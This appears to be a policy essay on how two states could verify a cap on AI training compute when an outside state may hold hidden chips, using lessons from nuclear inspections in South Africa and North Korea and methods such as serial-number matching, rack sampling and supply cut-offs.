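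Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can detect at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a response time of 180 days, the agreement can tolerate a site that satellites miss only under the limit of 10^27. Under a limit of 10^25, a single undetected site could hold six times the unknown capacity the agreement can tolerate, and under 10^24 it could hold sixty times as much. A and B could make the limit of 10^25 workable by responding within 29 days, but the limit of 10^24 would require a response in under three days.

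Even at 10^27, the margin for error is smaller than the table suggests, because the detection floor applies to each site, while the tolerable unknown covers all of C's hidden chips together. Seventeen sites just below the floor would together exceed the tolerable 160,000 chips, if C could link them for one run. If C were actively hiding its sites, a site with up to 100,000 chips might escape notice, and two sites of that size would also exceed 160,000.

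A count of chips from production and trade would cover chips at many small sites, but it has its own error. For China, the estimated number of chips in the country had a range of about 1.5 million, more than nine times the tolerable unknown for the most lenient cap. So A and B could search well enough for large sites and still know too little about the total.

### What the calculation assumes

Like the earlier table of training times, these figures assume a fixed chip speed and a single run that uses all the chips without interruption. If C's run is slower, A and B can tolerate a larger stock. The figures also assume the run starts when the response clock starts.

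The run size should be the smallest run that A and B consider dangerous, which need not be the cap. If they set the cap at 10^25 FLOP but think danger begins at 10^26, the tolerable unknown at 180 days is 16,000 chips, just above the detection floor. The tolerable unknown falls as methods improve. If the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, even the 160,000 chips allowed for a 10^27 run would fall to about 18,000 after two years.

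A response time of 180 days may also be optimistic. If A and B have a 20% chance each year of discovering a hidden project, they have only about a 10% chance of finding it within 180 days. They would need about three years to have a 50% chance, and in that time about 25,000 chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. They would also need time to interpret what they found. American agencies argued for about four years over whether there was a missile gap, and in four years 20,000 chips could complete the same run.

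A response must also be able to stop or offset the run. As Daley points out, if C's system is finished and copied before anyone acts, A and B have found out too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. They can compel a party to pause while inspectors look, if the treaty provides for it. Because C is outside the treaty, they may have to cut off its supplies, apply pressure or resume their own development, and those responses can take longer to have an effect.

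A and B should count C's known chips as well as its hidden ones, because C is outside the agreement and nobody inspects either. In a party's territory, inspectors watch the known chips, so only the hidden ones matter. If C has 100,000 known chips, a limit of 160,000 leaves room for only 60,000 hidden ones. China's estimated two million chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks. By this test, none of the proposed caps could work with China outside the agreement, however well outsiders counted its chips.

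How much error an agreement can tolerate depends on the definition of danger. The AI Futures Project asks how long a covert project would need to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so it can tolerate far more hidden chips than someone who worries about a single run above a fixed number of FLOP. The formula suits A and B if they fear what one system could do, but if they mainly fear being overtaken, they also need to know how fast they could catch up.

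### From a range to a decision

A and B can allow for error by dividing the tolerable unknown by the factor by which they may be underestimating C's stock. Russia had at least twice as much enriched uranium as outsiders thought, and perhaps 2.5 times as much. With a factor of 2.5, A and B should accept a run limit of 10^27 only if their best estimate of C's stock is below 64,000 chips instead of 160,000. With a factor of ten, the estimate would have to be below 16,000. If their response also took a year, it would have to be below 7,900, which is under the detection floor, so even the most lenient cap would fail.

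This method is weak because someone can always propose a larger factor. Estimating how likely C is to exceed the limit is more informative. Suppose A and B's best estimate is that C has 60,000 chips in total, and they are 90% sure it has between 20,000 and 180,000, a factor of three either way. If errors by a given factor are equally likely in both directions and follow a bell curve, there is about a 7% chance that C has more than 160,000.

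Whether a 7% chance of being surprised by C is acceptable depends on how the harm to A and B would compare with their gain from the cap. If the harm would be ten times the gain, they break even at a chance of about 9% and should keep the cap. If it would be fifty times the gain, they break even at 2% and should not keep the cap unless they can improve their position.

The next table shows what would change the 7%.

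| Estimate of C's stock | Response time | Chance that C could finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000, within a factor of 3 | 180 days | 7% |
| 60,000, within a factor of 2 | 180 days | 1% |
| 60,000, within a factor of 3 | 90 days | 0.6% |
| 60,000, within a factor of 10 | 180 days | 24% |

Halving the response time helps slightly more here than narrowing the range from a factor of three to a factor of two. It may also be easier, because A and B can prepare a response without learning more about C.

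The last row is a reason to be cautious about stated ranges. In June 1961 most American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers, when it had four. If A and B believe they know C's stock within a factor of three but know it only within a factor of ten, the chance of a dangerous surprise is more than three times what they think.

### Three inspections or seven

Technical experts cannot tell A and B how many times worse a surprise would be than losing the cap. Governments have usually decided how much doubt they can accept by bargaining, at home and with each other.

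In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, which would also give the visitors a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley, who retells the dispute as a warning for AI agreements, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

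Seismology could not settle whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random. They would visit the right one 6% of the time with three inspections and 14% of the time with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious sites. But whether a 6% or 14% chance would deter a state from cheating depends on how much it fears getting caught, which seismology can't measure.

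Besides the difference of four inspections, the two governments disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her account, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. One dispute was over whether a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. A cavity did muffle the blast, but how useful this would be to a cheat depended on the rock, how hard the digging was and what other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that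 made cheating easiest, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

Later American governments used a test close to the formula for the tolerable unknown. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This test allows small violations and depends as much on the response as on detection.

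American agencies had reasoned in a similar way during the missile gap. In an August 1960 estimate, they considered when the Soviet Union would be able to destroy American cities or bomber bases under each missile forecast. According to Parkinson and Potter, the forecasts of 400 and 700 missiles by mid-1963 implied practically the same threat until the end of 1960, and the dates by which the Soviet Union would be able to damage most of the bomber bases differed by only about six months. The extra 300 missiles mattered less to a decision about the bases in 1960 than one would expect from the argument over them.

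### Strictness and obstruction

The case for a strict standard is stronger for AI than it was for large nuclear arsenals. By 1986 the Soviet Union had so many warheads that another 12,000 probably changed little. A small hidden stock of AI chips could matter much more if one training run were enough to produce a dangerous system, and nobody can undo the run once copies of the system exist. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. If so, A and B could not correct their mistake, whereas the United States could correct its own when it learned about Russia's uranium.

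The stricter standard also makes sense because A and B can do less about C than about each other. They have no inspectors in C, and C breaks no promise by exceeding the limit, so they should want more warning about C than about each other.

A demand for certainty, on the other hand, can block any agreement, because nobody can prove that C has no hidden chips. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to present every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable, and to propose requirements that look technical but are meant to prevent it. The missile gap is a partial precedent. When the intelligence agencies found no missile sites, the Air Force took this as a sign that they were not collecting enough evidence, and no failed search could count against that view. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests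 of the individual services. But the Air Force may have been sincere. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the error to the impression that Soviet missile tests and space flights made on everyone, including the estimators, although the CIA had its own reputation to protect.

Demands for more evidence can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a loop in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, and its rivals, now less certain that it is complying, demand more access. C might also restrict access if A and B made their cap depend on knowing everything about C.

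C has the same number of hidden chips whether or not A and B sign, so refusing the cap doesn't remove the uncertainty. A and B should therefore compare the danger under the cap with the danger without it. The cap changes how far ahead they would be if C surprised them, and how much danger they create themselves. A critic who counts only the risk from C's hidden chips leaves out the danger that A and B create.

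The numbers help separate the two kinds of objection. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP with no safety margin, a critic who says that A and B can't see enough of C is right, because the 160 chips needed to reach the cap would fit in a container. But if the danger level is 10^27, the response time is 180 days and the outsider is believed to have only a few thousand chips, a critic who insists on finding every site of 1,000 chips is asking for much more than safety requires. That critic might still have a good argument, for example that the response would take two years, but would have to state it openly.

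It helps if A and B set the standard before they see the evidence. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the agencies now judged what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. The new forecasts were lower, and senators suspected that officials had changed the standard to make the gap disappear. A and B could avoid some of this suspicion by writing down the dangerous run size, the response time, the acceptable chance of a surprise, and a date for reviewing all three.

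Daley also proposes that experts test possible evasion methods under assumptions agreed in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. For sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trust could publish the conclusions and keep the methods secret. He has in mind an agreement between the US and China. C would not take part, so A and B would have to test the evasion methods in their own data centres and judge how well the results applied to C.

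## Obtaining a declaration and checking it

C could remove much of this uncertainty by issuing a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds, and letting A and B check it. It probably won't unless it expects to gain something.

### Why C might disclose

C may want the cap to survive because it slows down C's rivals, A and B. If A and B are about to abandon the cap because they think C has 200,000 chips, C gains by showing them that it has only 10,000. C might also disclose its chip count in exchange for something, such as permission to buy more chips.

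In theory, one state's disclosure can push others to disclose too. For example, three states outside the agreement might have 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 chips. A and B know the three numbers but not which state has which, so they treat each state as having the average, about 87,000. The state with 10,000 proves its number to avoid being suspected of having more. The average for the other two is then 125,000, so the state with 50,000 does the same, and A and B can infer that the remaining state has 200,000.

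States rarely behave like this. The chain works only if each state wants to look weak, can prove its number and loses nothing by proving it. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to look strong when it had four missile launchers. Japan refused to disclose its battleships in 1938, and disclosing them would have lost it an advantage. When a state wants to look weak, A and B have good reason to doubt what it tells them, so it has to let them check for themselves.

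### What inspectors would learn besides the number

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to catch cheating may also teach it how to win a war against the state it is inspecting. Sometimes no level of access is both enough to catch cheating and safe for the inspected state. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state can show that it isn't cheating by giving the other side enough access.

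Their model makes the first of these conditions exact. Call the monitoring state A and the state that might arm C. In each period C can try to arm in secret, which costs it k and works with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for later periods, C can be relied on to keep a deal only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is what C expects to gain by cheating, where G is how much better off C would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is what C expects to lose, where S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. S is therefore the most A can offer C for complying. C loses that reward if its attempt works or if A notices it.

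If λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 50 and S = 10, cheating is worth 4 to C, and A has to detect at least a third of failed attempts to deter it. If A can detect only a fifth with satellites and spies, C has to let inspectors in. But if inspectors who could detect a third would also learn enough for A to do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, A would break it, so there is no deal that both would keep.

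Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it wasn't hiding weapons, because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that the weapons programmes were over, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them. Limits on large warships worked better because spies could check them. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

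The cases fit the theory, but it is hard to disprove, because a state with something to hide will also complain about spying. Gallagher and some other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because neither government will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. Under either explanation, C is unlikely to open its data centres just because A and B ask.

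### Secrecy as protection for a small force

A weaker state can make a similar argument without mentioning inspectors. A state with 1,000 missiles would still have 900 if a rival found and destroyed 100 of them, but a state with ten might lose them all in one attack. The weaker state therefore needs to keep its missiles' locations secret, and perhaps their number too. China has long defended its nuclear secrecy this way.

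Secrecy and obstruction have had mixed results for the states that used them. Soviet secrecy hid how few missiles the country had, but it also strengthened the case for building more American ones. Iraq's obstruction didn't protect it. North Korea did better, keeping its plutonium and getting an offer of two power reactors.

C has more reason to withhold the locations of its chips than the total number. If A knew where C's data centres were, it could sabotage them or try to break into their networks. From a total, A could work out how quickly C could finish a large training run, but not which sites to attack. Large data centres can't be moved and satellites can usually find them, so C gives up less by declaring those than by declaring small ones.

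Inspections would reveal much more than a total. Daley notes that a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn such things as how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. He cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missiles in silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian objects, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen. A data centre is somewhere in between, since it is large and easy to recognise but may both run a chatbot and do work for an intelligence agency.

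Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let C verify which data the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they weren't supposed to see. He considers it unproven that anyone can do this against a state. C would also have to worry about data that look harmless today, because a better AI system could extract more from them in ten years.

### From a published total to full inspection

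The least intrusive way for C to disclose its capacity is to publish a total. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many supporters of binding arms control turned to voluntary transparency in the 1990s because they thought it could reduce nuclear dangers faster.

In 1997 nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed to report their stocks of civilian plutonium every year under an arrangement called INFCIRC/549. The arrangement sets no cap and leaves out plutonium for weapons. China stopped reporting after its figures for 2016, which broke no legal obligation because the arrangement isn't a treaty. The United States has also published the size of its nuclear stockpile, starting in 2010 with a figure of 5,113 warheads, although no treaty limited that total. Later administrations sometimes declined to update the figure.

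A and B can't confirm a total on its own, but they can compare it with their own estimate. If they had estimated 60,000 chips and C declares 80,000, they learn that their method misses some. If C declares 30,000, either C is lying or A and B's method counts too many, and they have a specific question to ask C.

In a reciprocal exchange, each side hands over detailed figures because the other does. The United States and Russia did this under the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. C could exchange figures with A and B without accepting their cap. But an exchange can stop when relations get worse. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

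C could also give its figures to a body that both sides trust to keep them secret. South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, an inventory of its highly enriched uranium in 1991, and the exact amount was still classified 28 years later, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). The public has only outside estimates, such as the one in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), which put total production at about 990 kilograms with an average enrichment of 68%. Such a body can therefore keep a secret for decades, but A and B would have to accept its findings without seeing the figures.

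C could use cryptography to submit a list of its chips without showing it to anyone. It would run the list through a function that produces a short code, then publish the code. When inspectors visited a site, C would reveal only the entries for that site, and the inspectors could check them against the code. C could not change the list afterwards without changing the code, and it would not have disclosed the addresses of its other sites.

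Visits differ from full inspections mainly in that C chooses what to show. In a full inspection, the inspectors pick the place and time, take measurements and can ask for sites that C did not list. In 1992, North Korea's foreign minister told an American delegation that inspectors could see facilities that weren't on the country's inventory (Los Angeles Times, 1992). North Korea refused when the inspectors asked to see two of them.

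### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness by examining what was declared. Completeness is much harder to check, and most states' declarations have never been confirmed as complete. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the IAEA concluded for 2022 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 countries. For another 106 that accept its comprehensive inspections, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

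The IAEA used to concentrate on checking that what states declared was correct. In a discussion published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that his colleagues concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that this wasn't enough. South Africa was the next test case.

### South Africa: rebuilding a production history

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its inventory in October. The IAEA's members asked it to check that the inventory was complete, so the inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium the country should have had.

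That meant reconstructing the history of two enrichment plants. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989. The inspectors wanted more, so South Africa added the accounts of both plants, a history of imports and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Its agreement required it to keep records for only five years. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) notes that many went back to the mid-1970s and that "fortunately" nobody had destroyed them.

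The inspectors calculated a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons. Enrichment concentrates this isotope but doesn't create or destroy it, so all the uranium-235 in the natural uranium must end up in the enriched product, the depleted waste or the equipment. If the product and waste contain too little of it, some product may be missing from the declaration.

Small errors in the waste matter a great deal in this calculation. If the waste still contained 0.4% uranium-235, making 990 kilograms of product at 68% would have taken about 215 tonnes of natural uranium and left almost as much waste. A mistake of 0.01 percentage points in measuring that waste would shift the balance by about 21 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a weapon. (The 0.4% is an assumption, chosen to show the scale.)

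In 1992 the balance did not add up for either plant, probably because the managers had thought the depleted uranium nearly worthless and had no formal programme to control how they measured it. However, the pilot plant's electricity use, operating logs and registers of material agreed with each other and with the declared production. South Africa supplied all of these records and could have falsified them, but it would have had to do so consistently across fifteen years.

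The inspectors also visited a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp. Their hosts described it as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing, because none had taken place there. But the site had two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It had melted down their uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect. According to the U.S. Congress, the inventory South Africa declared included this uranium. South Africa had concealed the uranium's past use in weapons, which the NPT didn't oblige it to disclose. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the corporation,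 said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. His account is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

After making four more visits and examining thousands more records, the inspectors had substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, partly because technical reports described chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. The inspectors also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) calls it "reasonable to conclude" that this amount matched the declaration.

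Some doubt remained. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made uranium for power stations, was unresolved, and the Belfer Center confirms that work on it continued after the report. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it gave to the weapons programme. It had withheld the shipping documents for some imports to protect its suppliers, and had destroyed most of the classified papers by the day before de Klerk's announcement. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining design archive after three months, because the drawings could have helped others build a bomb.

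South Africa was an unusually easy case because it had already given up its weapons and had little left to protect. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. South Africa was in the middle of such a change, but A and B can't count on C being in one.

### North Korea: samples that did not match

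North Korea submitted its first inventory on 4 May 1992, nearly five years after its inspection agreement was due to take effect. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean plutonium production* notes that this is too little for even a crude bomb. But the reactor had a heat output of 25 megawatts, so at full power it could have made 100 grams in four or five days and 8 kilograms, the IAEA's benchmark for a weapon, in about a year.

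The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from extracting it. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and waste from a batch should match the plutonium from the same batch. Inspectors can also date the extraction by measuring americium, which forms as the isotope plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes whatever americium has already formed. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed a year after extraction, and about 9% after two years.

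By July 1992 the results contradicted the declaration. The plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel or the waste. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that the analyses pointed to several extraction operations instead of one. North Korea had therefore probably separated more plutonium than it declared, but the inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more. They told their hosts that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms".

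More waste might have settled the question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two apparent waste stores that North Korea had disguised with trees. Inspectors had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control. They later learned that it had an underground level. When they asked to return and to see the second site, North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using another country's intelligence.

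The IAEA replied that a military label didn't exempt a site and offered to discuss ways to protect other secrets. In February 1993 it formally demanded access. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said that inspectors could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not accuse North Korea of building a bomb.

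The reactor's fuel rods offered another way to reconstruct the history. If the fuel in 1994 was the first load, the rods would show eight years of use, because the reactor had started in 1986. Less use would mean that North Korea had removed an earlier load and could have extracted its plutonium. Inspectors needed to know each rod's position, because fuel is used up faster in some parts of a reactor than in others. In May 1994 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, warned the United Nations that his staff could not take samples properly (Los Angeles Times, 1994). North Korean technicians then finished unloading about 8,000 rods into baskets in no particular order, according to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, and so destroyed the evidence.

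The United States settled for a freeze under the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and inspection of the waste stores was postponed for at least five years. In Fischer's reading, Washington could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept further production. That resembles a judgement that the unknown amount was tolerable, although a few kilograms could already have been enough for a weapon. As of 2005, the IAEA had still not been able to verify North Korea's declaration.

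As a party to the NPT, North Korea had a legal duty to admit inspectors. C has no such duty, and chips are also harder to check than plutonium because A and B can't sample a chip to learn what it did last year. They would depend on records, as the inspectors in South Africa did.

### Matching a list of chips to sales

The checks on chips divide in much the same way as the nuclear ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that declared uses of chips are what the owner claims from verifying that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. It considers only activities that take thousands of chips for several months.

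C's declaration would start with a list of each chip's model, serial number and location. A and B could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records without entering C. If a manufacturer in A sold 95,000 chips to buyers in C, and C lists 80,000, then C has to explain the other 15,000. Some will have failed or gone abroad, and C should have records of that. This comparison is the closest equivalent to the uranium balance, and it has the same weakness, since either carelessness or dishonesty can leave a gap.

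The comparison can also reveal smuggled chips. If a serial number on C's list belongs to a chip that the manufacturer sold to a Malaysian server company, the chip was probably smuggled. C therefore has a reason to leave smuggled chips off the list unless A promises not to punish C or the smugglers. A and B would have to decide whether they care more about enforcing export controls or about getting a complete count. The sales records for chips that C makes itself are in C, so A and B would have to estimate production from outside.

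### How many racks to check

Inspectors can't open every rack, but they don't need to. If C's list has N racks, D of the entries are false and inspectors check n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next rack was declared honestly, given that all the earlier ones were. For a long list and a small sample, the result is close to 1 − (1 − D/N)^n. The table assumes a list of 1,000 racks.

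| False entries | 10 racks checked | 50 racks checked | 100 racks checked | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 93% | over 99% | 57 |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 450 |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 950 |

If each rack holds 72 chips, as some of Nvidia's do, 50 false entries cover 3,600 chips, and inspectors need only 57 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false entry. Five false entries cover 360 chips, and inspectors need 450 checks for the same chance. A and B could ignore 360 chips under a lenient cap, but not under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with a response time of 180 days, because 160 H100s would be enough to reach that cap in that time.

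The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the racks and that C doesn't learn their choice in time to fix anything. If C puts a fifth of its racks in military sites and closes those sites to inspectors, it can confine all the false entries to them, and checks elsewhere will never find them. C could also move the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. The IAEA dealt with this in South Africa by checking the stocks at different plants at almost the same time.

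A bigger limitation is that this sample only tests correctness, because it can't include a rack that C left off the list. To test completeness, inspectors should instead draw serial numbers from the manufacturers' records and ask C to produce the chips. If C has hidden a tenth of the chips it bought, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip. One missing chip is weak evidence of hiding, since chips break, but ten missing out of 29 would be hard to explain.

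### Checking what the chips do

After counting the chips, A and B may want to know what C uses them for. Under a cap on training runs, they would need to find out whether C's unexplained computation is enough for a forbidden run.

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If C's declared work accounts for 6.8 million, the other 400,000 could provide about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is just over half of a 10^24 FLOP run, so two such months would be enough to complete one. A 5% error in measuring the site's activity would hide nearly as much. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentages would hide ten times as much computation.

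Power meters can show roughly how hard the chips worked. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can distinguish training from ordinary use if a state is trying to deceive the monitors. Temporary access to C's code would help, because inspectors could record the power readings that known work produces.

Monitoring the network gives better evidence, since chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Devices on the cables could copy this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option, which is to restrict the connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link only fast enough to carry text. The chips could still run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run.

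The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. While training a model, C would save snapshots of it at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a snapshot at random, run the declared code and data from that point, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. They would repeat only a small sample, which would take far less computation than the original run. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and C could design code or data to pass the test while hiding what it really did. Baker and colleagues list detecting such deception as an open research problem.

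Inspectors would also need somewhere to run the check, because C won't want its code on A's computers and A won't trust a result from C's. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre whose hardware both sides have examined, which would do the calculation and release only the verdict, though nobody has built one for this purpose.

### What C might accept, and what is ready

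The table gives a rough judgement of how the checks would work with a non-party that grants only limited access.

| Check | What C has to allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching serial numbers to sales | a list, which it can lodge with a third body | usable now for chips from cooperating manufacturers |
| Counting randomly chosen racks | visits at short notice | usable now |
| Cameras at known sites | permanent equipment in its buildings | usable now |
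| Chips that report their location | new or modified hardware | not secure against a state |
| Power and network monitoring | devices attached to its chips | needs development and testing |
| Re-running declared work | code and data in a jointly trusted data centre | needs development and testing |

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says inspections and cameras could start almost immediately. Location reporting relies on how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

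The researchers differ somewhat on how soon the more advanced checks could work. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, without speculative technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible workaround for every problem they identified, but expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure monitoring processor could be ready to attach to existing chips in under two years. All of these estimates assume that the inspected state cooperates with the installation, which a state outside the agreement may never do.

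If C offered to let A and B test a model instead of counting C's chips, A and B would have to make sure C hadn't substituted a weaker model. A sealed section of a chip could confirm that the tested model is the one C trained or uses, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

A and B should probably ask first for the serial numbers, then for a few visits to sites they choose. These would confirm that C has at least what it declared, and would show if it had left out many chips bought from foreign manufacturers. They would do little to find undeclared chips that were made domestically or smuggled in, so A and B would still need production estimates and searches for those.

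They could also ask C to preserve its purchase records, electricity bills and training logs, even if it won't show them to anyone yet. This would be a small burden on C and would reveal nothing for now. The inspectors in South Africa could reconstruct the past because old records had survived well beyond the required five years. In North Korea, according to a letter from Blix to the UN Security Council (1996), talks about preserving the remaining evidence had made no progress by late 1996, more than two years after the fuel rods went into the baskets.

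## Restricting what non-parties can acquire

If C refuses every check, A and B can still try to stop it from getting more chips. They would not learn how many C has. But if nothing new arrives, C can never have more than it had when the supply stopped, so A and B's uncertainty stops growing.

### An unknown stock over three years

Suppose A and B think C has between 50,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents and adds between 40,000 and 120,000 a year from suppliers that nobody monitors. Suppose also that a tenth of the chips C has at the start of each year fail or go out of use by the end of it. The table compares this case with a complete cut-off and with a cut-off that smugglers partly evade.

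| C's new supply | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 120,000 a year | 85,000–255,000 | 117,000–350,000 | 145,000–435,000 |
| None | 45,000–135,000 | 41,000–122,000 | 36,000–109,000 |
| Up to 20,000 smuggled a year | 45,000–155,000 | 41,000–160,000 | 36,000–164,000 |

The gap between the low and high values starts at 100,000 chips. After three years, it grows to 290,000 if unmonitored supply continues and shrinks to 73,000 if there is no supply.

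Smuggling can easily offset the chips lost to wear. At a loss rate of 10%, a stock of 150,000 loses 15,000 chips a year, so the high value rises if smugglers bring in more than that. In the long run, the stock approaches the yearly inflow divided by the loss rate. With 20,000 smuggled chips a year, that is 200,000, however many C started with.

The loss rate is a guess, since MIRI expects hidden stocks to shrink as chips burn out but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. If hardly any chips fail, a complete cut-off would keep C's stock at 150,000 chips without reducing it, and A and B should plan for that number.

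They shouldn't count on obsolescence either. An old chip does as many operations per second as it did when it was new, so it contributes just as much to a training run of a fixed size. It does fall behind newer chips, which matters if A and B fear being overtaken by C. Better methods also make every chip more useful. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, after three years the 109,000 chips left in the second row can do what about three million could have done at the start.

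A cut-off therefore limits C's chips but not what C can do with them, and it may not slow C's search for better methods much. MIRI cites early research which found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s.

The limit also applies only from the day supply stops. If C expects a cut-off, it will buy as much as it can beforehand, just as Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the American controls of December 2024. A long public negotiation would give C time to do this.

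### Chemicals and refrigerants

Two treaties restrict trade with states that haven't joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other members. Since April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, to a non-party, because industry uses them in very large amounts. But the buyer's government must certify who will use the chemicals, what they will be used for, and that they won't be transferred again.

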